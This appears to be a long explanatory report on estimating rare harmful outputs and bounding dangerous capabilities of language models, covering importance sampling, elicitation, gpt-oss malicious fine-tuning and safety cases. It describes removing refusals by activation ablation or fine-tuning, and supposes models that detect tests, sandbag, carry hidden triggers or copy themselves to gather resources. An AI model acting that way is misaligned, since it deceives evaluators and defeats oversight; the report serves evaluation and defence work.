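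A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one fixed sentence understates the danger. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They first asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 random answers were sampled per question. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

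Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, and importance sampling reduces the number. Testers create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, the estimate from k answers is

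(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of these answers is 2,000 times as likely as in the original. Among 500 samples, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise. In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller because p(x)/q(x), fixed at 1/2,000 in this example, varies between answers, and a few large values can dominate the sum.

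To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which it differs, and partly remove the activity along that direction. This weakens the model's refusals. If they remove too much, the unsafe version writes answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimates become unstable. They therefore mix in some of the original model's word probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

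Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They checked this against 10,000 ordinary answers per question and left out questions for which none of those answers was harmful. The check is therefore weak evidence about much smaller probabilities, although they report some estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

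The estimate can also be too low, without any warning, if the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version rarely writes, because most sets of samples will not include them. Mistakes by the AI model that judges the answers can also skew the estimate. With ordinary sampling, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would make a true rate of one in 10,000 look 11 times higher. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, the estimated rate for that harm will be zero. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

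A reliable estimate for one question may not apply to another wording of it. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 rewordings of each question, none of them meant to get around the safeguards. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the risk from new questions. If a share F of the tested questions have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of questions exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new questions will. They calculated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and found that it predicted the risk in the other 70% well.

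This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. The new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split probably put rewrites of the same question in both. The formula also gives a zero chance of a question worse than any already tested, because F is then 1, so predicting a worse one requires extrapolating the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but they did not try this.

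Developers can also use this kind of sampling to make a model safer. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find bad outputs, then train the original to produce them less often. Developers who do this should measure the remaining risk with a different sampler, because the training will have removed mainly the failures the first sampler could find.

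### Estimating a tail without finding the trigger

Some failures may depend on a trigger that testers never think of. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The centre's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one.

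The centre illustrates the idea with a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are unusually large at once. If each is large for one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But as with a reactor's safeguards, a common cause can make this estimate far too low. If one input in a million makes all 20 quantities large together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶.

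A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. To apply the idea to a whole network, an analyst starts with a probability distribution over inputs, approximates the distribution of values after the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. The simplest version describes each layer by the averages of its values and the correlations between those values.

The Alignment Research Center considers this procedure fundamentally flawed, partly because it loses track of how the network calculated each value. Suppose the first layer answers a complicated yes-or-no question about the input, and the second layer answers the same question again and checks whether the answers agree. They always agree, but an analyst who treats them as unrelated coin flips would estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

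Accurate estimates are also infeasible to compute in general. The centre hopes that rough ones will be enough, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should do so much more often than a harmless model would by accident. It acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested both approaches on small language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction for the next token, using tokens for which this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For importance sampling, they searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias this search introduced.

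The alternative, activation extrapolation, starts from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. One version splits each set of values into a part that affects the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, and some of these may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

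Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton compared the methods after adjusting each one's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know for a real model. Parulekar and Liu also found that searches for the rarest tokens often fail and give an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoids this but tends to overestimate the probabilities, because the parts it recombines are not really independent.

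Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely stages. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be the last of eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has occurred. The algorithm starts with many sets of internal values, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

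For a worst-case bound, an overestimate is the safer error, but none of these methods limits how far an estimate can fall below the truth. The staged method's accuracy depends on how well the analyst has modelled the network's internal values. The evidence comes only from single-token predictions by small models. A catastrophic action by a large model could involve thousands of tokens, and the Alignment Research Center does not yet know how to build a reliable detector for such actions.

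### A proposed certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators require a numerical bound on failure probability before a high-risk AI system enters service. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the certificate covers. The developer would then use two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system meets the limit. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals.

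To test an image classifier, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an image and records, for each copy, the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a random alteration would cause an error. gRoMA averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error. gRoMA uses only images that the classifier gets right before alteration, so the certified rate doesn't include mistakes on unaltered images.

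The certificate depends on the bell curve, but the evidence for the curve comes from failures much more common than those Levy and Perl want to certify against. For language models, the confidence values often don't fit the curve when the alterations are random typing errors. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one such test, but the failure rate there was about 5 to 6%. An error of 0.17 points is 1.7 million times the 10⁻⁹ limit they adopt from aviation. They accept that they cannot formally certify a system whose values don't fit the curve, and suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the values do fit, which leaves the other inputs uncertified.

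Another difficulty is the sampling margin, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. A margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. The zero-failure rule would require about 4.6 billion trials, some 500 million times fewer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but they do not calculate how many images it would require.

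They illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. They describe this as a proof of concept and leave testing on a deployed system to future work. The example shows what a certificate would contain, but not that any system could qualify for one at 10⁻⁹.

### What makes the estimates fail

An attacker who learns from each refusal can find failures far more often than random queries do. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 harmful questions. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions, and to 61% when they used the most dangerous rewrite of each. Jones and colleagues tested only queries that did not adapt to the model's answers, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. The Alignment Research Center suggests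 estimating how likely a team of testers is to find a failure, even if the team has not yet found one. That estimate would apply to real attackers only if they worked in a similar way to the testers.

Changes in what users ask can also make an estimate obsolete. Suppose a model fails on one query in ten million, and a new use then comes to account for 1% of queries. If the model fails on one in 1,000 of these, the overall failure rate rises about a hundredfold. A forecast, importance-sampling estimate or certificate based on the old queries would not account for this increase. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecasts. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range. Either precaution works only if it detects the change before the harm occurs.

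The estimates also assume that a model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Suppose a model recognises 99.9% of test queries as tests and behaves well on those, but fails on one in 100 of the queries it believes are real. Its failure rate is one in 100,000 during testing and one in 100 in use. More test queries, or a better way of sampling answers, would only measure the lower rate more precisely. The Alignment Research Center hopes that occasionally mistaking a test for real use will still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one, since a harmless model should almost never cause a catastrophe.

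If the test queries don't include the trigger, near misses may not reveal it. Suppose a phrase that appears in one query in ten million always causes a failure. A test of 100,000 queries has a 1% chance of including it, while a billion queries would include it about 100 times. The other queries reveal nothing about this failure, so the extreme value fit would miss it. Importance sampling from an unsafe version would miss it too, because it varies the answers but not the queries. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random alterations can also miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

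The centre's approach could in principle account for such a trigger, but only if the analyst's distribution of inputs gives it some probability. An analyst could cover the year 2032 by including future dates. Testers cannot produce a trigger that is the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle, and the centre acknowledges that its estimate could miss that failure too.

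## Finding the most an AI model can do

A determined user can often get much more out of a model than ordinary queries reveal. To bound what such a user could achieve, testers rely on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computation and training to draw out the most a model can do. Someone with more resources or a later technique may still draw out more, and evaluators call this difference the elicitation gap. Testers can narrow the gap, but they cannot measure what remains without knowing the model's true maximum.

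### How far the set-up can move a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. In September 2026, its organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees and remembers. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories into summaries. The table gives the scores, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

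| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, switching from the standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third. Astra scored higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

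A tester with only the standard harness would have had little warning of this. The scores at the three highest settings were 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%, so the gains were shrinking and the scores seemed to be levelling off far below 100%. The standard harness suits ARC Prize's purpose, which is to compare different companies' models on equal terms. But an attacker can use any harness, so a worst-case bound has to start from the higher score.

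The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself.

Similar changes can improve a model after its release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games with no change to the model itself. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, which also cut the model's output to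 a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. Strands Agents, which develops software for running AI agents, claims a larger increase for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents made the harness, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

### Choosing the adversary and removing refusals

Before testing, evaluators have to decide which adversary they are trying to match, in skill, money, time and access to the model. Otherwise, nobody can judge whether the search was thorough enough. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses elicitation experiments to represent different kinds of attacker. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Access also matters because a customer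 of an online service can usually only send prompts to the model, while someone who holds its weights (its internal parameters) can retrain it.

Testing only the released version of a model would miss much of what an attacker could do with it. The elicitation guidelines of METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, give three reasons for more extensive testing. Thieves or employees might modify the model, users will try many prompts that the testers did not, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks without removing the underlying ability.

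Evaluators then remove the model's trained refusals, since a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. Suppose a model refuses 60% of dangerous questions and answers half of the rest correctly. It scores 20%, but if it is equally able on the questions it refused, it could answer 50% correctly. Evaluators usually remove refusals with a short round of extra training that rewards the model for complying. They should check general benchmarks afterwards, because careless training can damage the abilities they want to measure.

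*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) studied how much capability refusals hide by comparing models with and without their safeguards. The gap in effective dangerous capability grew with model size in both families it covered, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, but two families are too few to establish a general pattern. The paper calculates effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on related harmless ones, so the result could be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions.

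### Adding tools, computation and training

Tools such as a command line or web browser can make a model much more capable, and so can a scaffold, which is a program that guides the model through a long task. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Building good tools takes skilled staff, but a tester who leaves the tools out may mistake a poor test set-up for a limit of the model.

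Models also do better when they can work longer, but testers usually limit the number of tokens a model can use per task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Each doubling of the limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the cost of further gains rises quickly.

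Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for one generation may lead evaluators to underestimate the next by much more.

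In two simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Attackers can get this improvement without much skill. AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, because without the limit they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do.

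More computation does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model in AISI's tests stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a technical paper behind AISI's results, describes tests that let a model submit up to 999 answers in a single run, which makes them suitable for modelling an attacker who can tell which answer worked.

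Some attackers can afford to go further and improve the system itself. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, were enough to raise an agent's score on a set of security puzzles by more than 40% relative to the baseline. An increase of that size would raise a score from 50% to 70%. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the eight hours cost $24, and an attacker with a million dollars could afford more than 300,000 hours.

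Training a model on material from the dangerous field can teach it skills that no prompt would bring out. This is often the most expensive step, because specialists have to collect or write suitable data. If testers leave it out, their result doesn't cover adversaries who can retrain the model, which includes anyone who downloads an open model.

### Deciding when to stop

A team that hopes for a low score could stop testing as soon as it has one. METR therefore proposes a stopping rule for testers to adopt before they begin.

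1. They divide the tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the system, and a test set, which they keep for the final measurement.
2. They sort failures on the development set by how easy they are to fix. Spurious failures, such as refusals and software bugs, need only a small correction. Real failures have no obvious fix. In between are trade-offs, where a change that helps with some tasks may harm performance on others.
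3. They work through the most important causes of failure. They may stop when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with either every major cause, or the five largest, with new causes now appearing.
4. They run the test set. If a spurious failure appears, they fix it or count the attempt as a success. The other failures stand.

An outsider can check from the transcripts whether the testers followed the rule. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Sorting the failures also requires judgement, and a tester who calls a fixable failure real will make the model look less capable than it is.

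AISI is working on a test of whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as its computing budget rises. It also describes a proposal from Irregular, a security company, to find the budget at which each success costs the least. That budget would suit a criminal looking for cheap attacks, but a government that needs only one success could spend well beyond it.

Testers can check their procedure with a positive control, a model they know has the ability. One option is a password-locked model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Such controls help estimate how often the procedure finds an ability that is there. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that testers also need to estimate how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

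Good evidence that a procedure works requires many control models. Even if the procedure finds the hidden ability in ten models out of ten, the zero-failure rule still allows a chance of up to 26% that it will miss the ability in the next model. An ability that trainers have deliberately locked may also be easier to recover than one that nobody has drawn out. A real model may also underperform on purpose, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a safety case based only on observed behaviour has to assume that the model is not doing this.

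### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. It cannot recall the weights or stop people from retraining the models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two risk areas where they thought extra training might matter most. They called this malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

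They assumed a technically skilled adversary who could collect specialised data, spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, and use good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. But they assumed the adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch. To represent the most sophisticated attackers, they used OpenAI's own best training methods.

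In one kind of fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. In the other, they trained it in the dangerous fields. For biology, they combined specialist data with training in web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions and gave it access to a command line and the web.

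OpenAI calls its threshold for serious concern "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model the company had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On one set of questions, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web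 browsing.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles remained below o3's, and their slight rise was within the margin of error. Other techniques, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

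The model card, OpenAI's published description of gpt-oss, lists 30 trials for each of these network tests. If the model fails all 30 trials on one network, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 9.5% on its success rate per attempt. An attacker with that rate would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

Many of the remaining failures had little to do with cybersecurity: the model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and stopped too early. METR's guidelines would class some of these failures as spurious, including stopping with plenty of budget left. The extra training did not remove them, which suggests that they are harder to fix than the word "spurious" implies, though a better scaffold might have helped. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic and that their training data was limited and did not cover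 some relevant skills. They also did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's upper bound, while it calls the cybersecurity results likely lower bounds that better elicitation could substantially increase. The elicitation effort was similar in both fields, so the same caution should apply to biology.

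If o3 is safe enough and gpt-oss is weaker, gpt-oss should be safe enough too, but only if the tests rank the two models correctly on the dangerous task itself. AISI later found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, even when they are better overall. A model that is weaker on average can therefore be stronger at one dangerous task.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same fine-tuning or tools, and they acknowledged that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. If a rival matches gpt-oss even without them, then gpt-oss probably adds little to what attackers already have, but if gpt-oss does better, the extra work may be the reason. They concluded that the release might slightly increase the risk in biology. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could gradually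 reach a dangerous level.

### METR's review of the study

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to examine its fine-tuning method. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. It had seen an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and preliminary results from applying the same kind of training to another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

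METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to recommendations about elicitation or further tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with obtainable data. This limit kept the review practical, but it excluded any important weakness that would take longer to fix, and people who download an open model can work on it for years.

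By METR's count, OpenAI fully adopted eight of the 17, including five of the six urgent ones. METR writes that OpenAI reported nine. The difference may come from the sixth urgent item, which METR considered partly addressed. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers.

OpenAI's claim that o3-level models were below High depended heavily on one biology test, ProtocolQA, which measures how well models find errors in laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten the expert benchmark on OpenAI's other three biology tests. After the reviewers raised concerns, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran every model. It also added training data closer to the test, reported how refusals affected the scores, and created a new test of similar skills, on which o3 was again below the expert benchmark.

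OpenAI was advised to give the model several attempts at each task in every evaluation and keep the best one. It adopted this advice only in part, because it expected little further gain. METR also asked how performance changed with more computation in both biology and cybersecurity. According to METR, OpenAI supplied such results for only one evaluation.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published which results would put a model at High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them. METR could therefore check whether OpenAI had tried hard to raise the scores, but not how close the scores were to the threshold. METR also did not assess adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for its own research and then publish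 the new weights, giving less well-funded attackers abilities they could not have developed themselves.

### Whether an upper bound is possible

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) argues that testing cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached the maximum, because a new scaffold or further training might always produce more. Combining a model's scores on separate skills does not give a limit either, because a model that lacks one skill needed for a dangerous task might learn it from instructions in the prompt.

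One test measured whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. In the original evaluation, it succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. Similar gaps may be common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports METR's finding that on some tasks the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did. It adds that slow publication, limited access to models and incomplete reporting can also cause published scores to understate what current systems can do.

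Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed search cannot establish an absolute limit. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can use a narrower claim, for example that nobody with less than a million dollars and no access to the weights will get the model to do a certain task within the next six months. To support this claim, the testers need to search harder than any such adversary could, but they don't need to find the model's true maximum. They can give themselves advantages such as more money, a version of the model without refusals and the ability to retrain it.

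Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this for misuse by people. They think evaluators could in principle assess such risks if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. They think evaluators could probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not well-funded governments. If the evaluators' advantage depends on access to the weights, the bound also depends on nobody stealing them.

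The stated period matters because an attacker's money buys more computation as prices fall. If the price halved every six months, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after two years, so testers who want a two-year bound would need to use 16 times what the attacker can afford today. Even that would not cover new techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from 13.3% to 38.3% came from two settings, and the model produced less output. A shorter period leaves less time for such discoveries, but they can still come early.

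Such a bound is much harder to defend for open models such as gpt-oss. Attackers have the same weights as the testers, the developer cannot limit how long the bound must hold by withdrawing the model, and later techniques will work on copies people have already downloaded. The testing in the gpt-oss study matched a well-specified adversary using the methods of August 2025, but the study included no estimate of how long its conclusion would hold.

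The argument also does not extend to a model that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that no human tester has discovered, so it would not be enough for testers to outperform every human attacker.

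## Showing that a model is below a danger threshold

A developer that has searched for a dangerous ability without finding it still has to explain why the results show that the model is safe enough to release. The usual explanation is an inability argument, a safety case based on the claim that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. This argument uses scores on harmless tests to support a conclusion about a harm that nobody has observed.

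### From test scores to an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) starts with an outcome that the developer must prevent, such as terrorists making a biological weapon with a model's help. A red team, whose members think like attackers, lists ways to bring it about. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the team devises safe proxy tasks that any model capable of the real act should manage. If the model fails them even after training on similar tasks, the developer concludes that it cannot do the real act either.

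One example is a model that earns money online, copies itself and accumulates resources. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. This is a rule-out test, which is easier than the feared act, so failing it is evidence that the model can't do the feared act. Passing it proves little, because opening an account is much easier than earning a living.

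*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. Its main example is a technical non-expert using a model to attack critical national infrastructure. The table lists the argument's steps, from the outcome to the margin.

| Part of the argument | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | A non-expert attacks critical infrastructure with the model's help | The real attack is of a kind nobody listed |
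| Steps it needs | Finding a software flaw, then exploiting it | The attacker gets past a step without the model |
| Proxy task for each step | A set of security puzzles | The puzzles leave out a skill, or are harder than the real step |
| Score that rules the step out | The non-expert with the model does worse than a cybersecurity apprentice | The apprentices' scores come from too few people, or from people who didn't try hard |
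| Margin | A threshold set low enough to allow for later improvement | The model improves more than expected |

Showing that a model cannot do one step of an attack is enough to rule out the attack if every step is necessary and the attacker has no other way to complete that one. For example, a novice who relies on a model that cannot write exploit code cannot carry out an attack that needs such code. But an experienced programmer could use the same model to find the software flaw and then write the code alone, so the argument holds only for a stated kind of attacker.

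The score needs as much care as the task because sampling error can be large. Suppose non-experts with the model solve 20% of 50 puzzles, while ten apprentices working without it average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between their scores. The gap is 20 points, but sampling error makes it uncertain by about 17 points either way, so the true gap could be as small as three points.

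### The weakest link

Clymer and colleagues divide the argument into five claims:

1. A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out the strategies on the red team's list.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after further training.
3. That training reliably brings out any ability the model has.
4. The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.
5. The red team is about as good as real attackers, and the model itself, at finding harmful strategies.

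If a developer is 95% confident in each of the five claims, its confidence that all are true could be as low as 75%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, however the claims depend on one another, it needs 99% confidence in each. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats every claim as either true or false, and they suggest adding probabilities.

The fifth claim is the weakest, because no test gives evidence about strategies nobody has listed. Analysts of nuclear accidents had the same problem with paths missing from their event trees. Goemans and colleagues say uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. To reduce this uncertainty, they test the easiest attacks first, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works when attacks differ mainly in difficulty, but a model can be poor at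 ordinary attacks and good at an unfamiliar kind.

For unfamiliar attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than anyone can respond and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Monitoring also cannot support a conclusion, before release, that the model is below the threshold. Even if it works, it only shortens the time during which a wrong conclusion does damage.

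Claims about how much a model helps people also need data on what people can do without it. Goemans and colleagues warn that a lack of reliable data of this kind makes inability arguments less credible. In biology, the largest experiment to collect such data is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught participants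 the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, a step they had not planned before the trial.

| Measure | Success with AI relative to internet alone | 95% interval |
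|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed (4 of 77 against 5 of 76) | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, modelled | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, modelled | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first and last intervals both end at 2.62, but this is a coincidence, because they describe different quantities.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. The exception was the final stage of DNA assembly, a task for which the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials.

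### Why the trial does not exclude a doubling

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion of the core sequence, but that is not evidence that the difference is small. The interval for the observed ratio includes 2, so the data are compatible with AI doubling a novice's chance of success. If the true completion rates were 3.5% without AI and 7% with it, the internet group would still have had a 13% chance of five or more successes, and the AI group a 37% chance of four or fewer.

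The trial was also unlikely to detect a doubling of the completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the rate they observed in the internet group was much lower. They calculate that, at this lower rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which is nearly the same as a doubling of the rate when completion is so rare.

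The statistical model gives a narrower range but doesn't exclude a doubling either. If its estimate for a typical task is roughly log-normal, which fits the published figures, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate.

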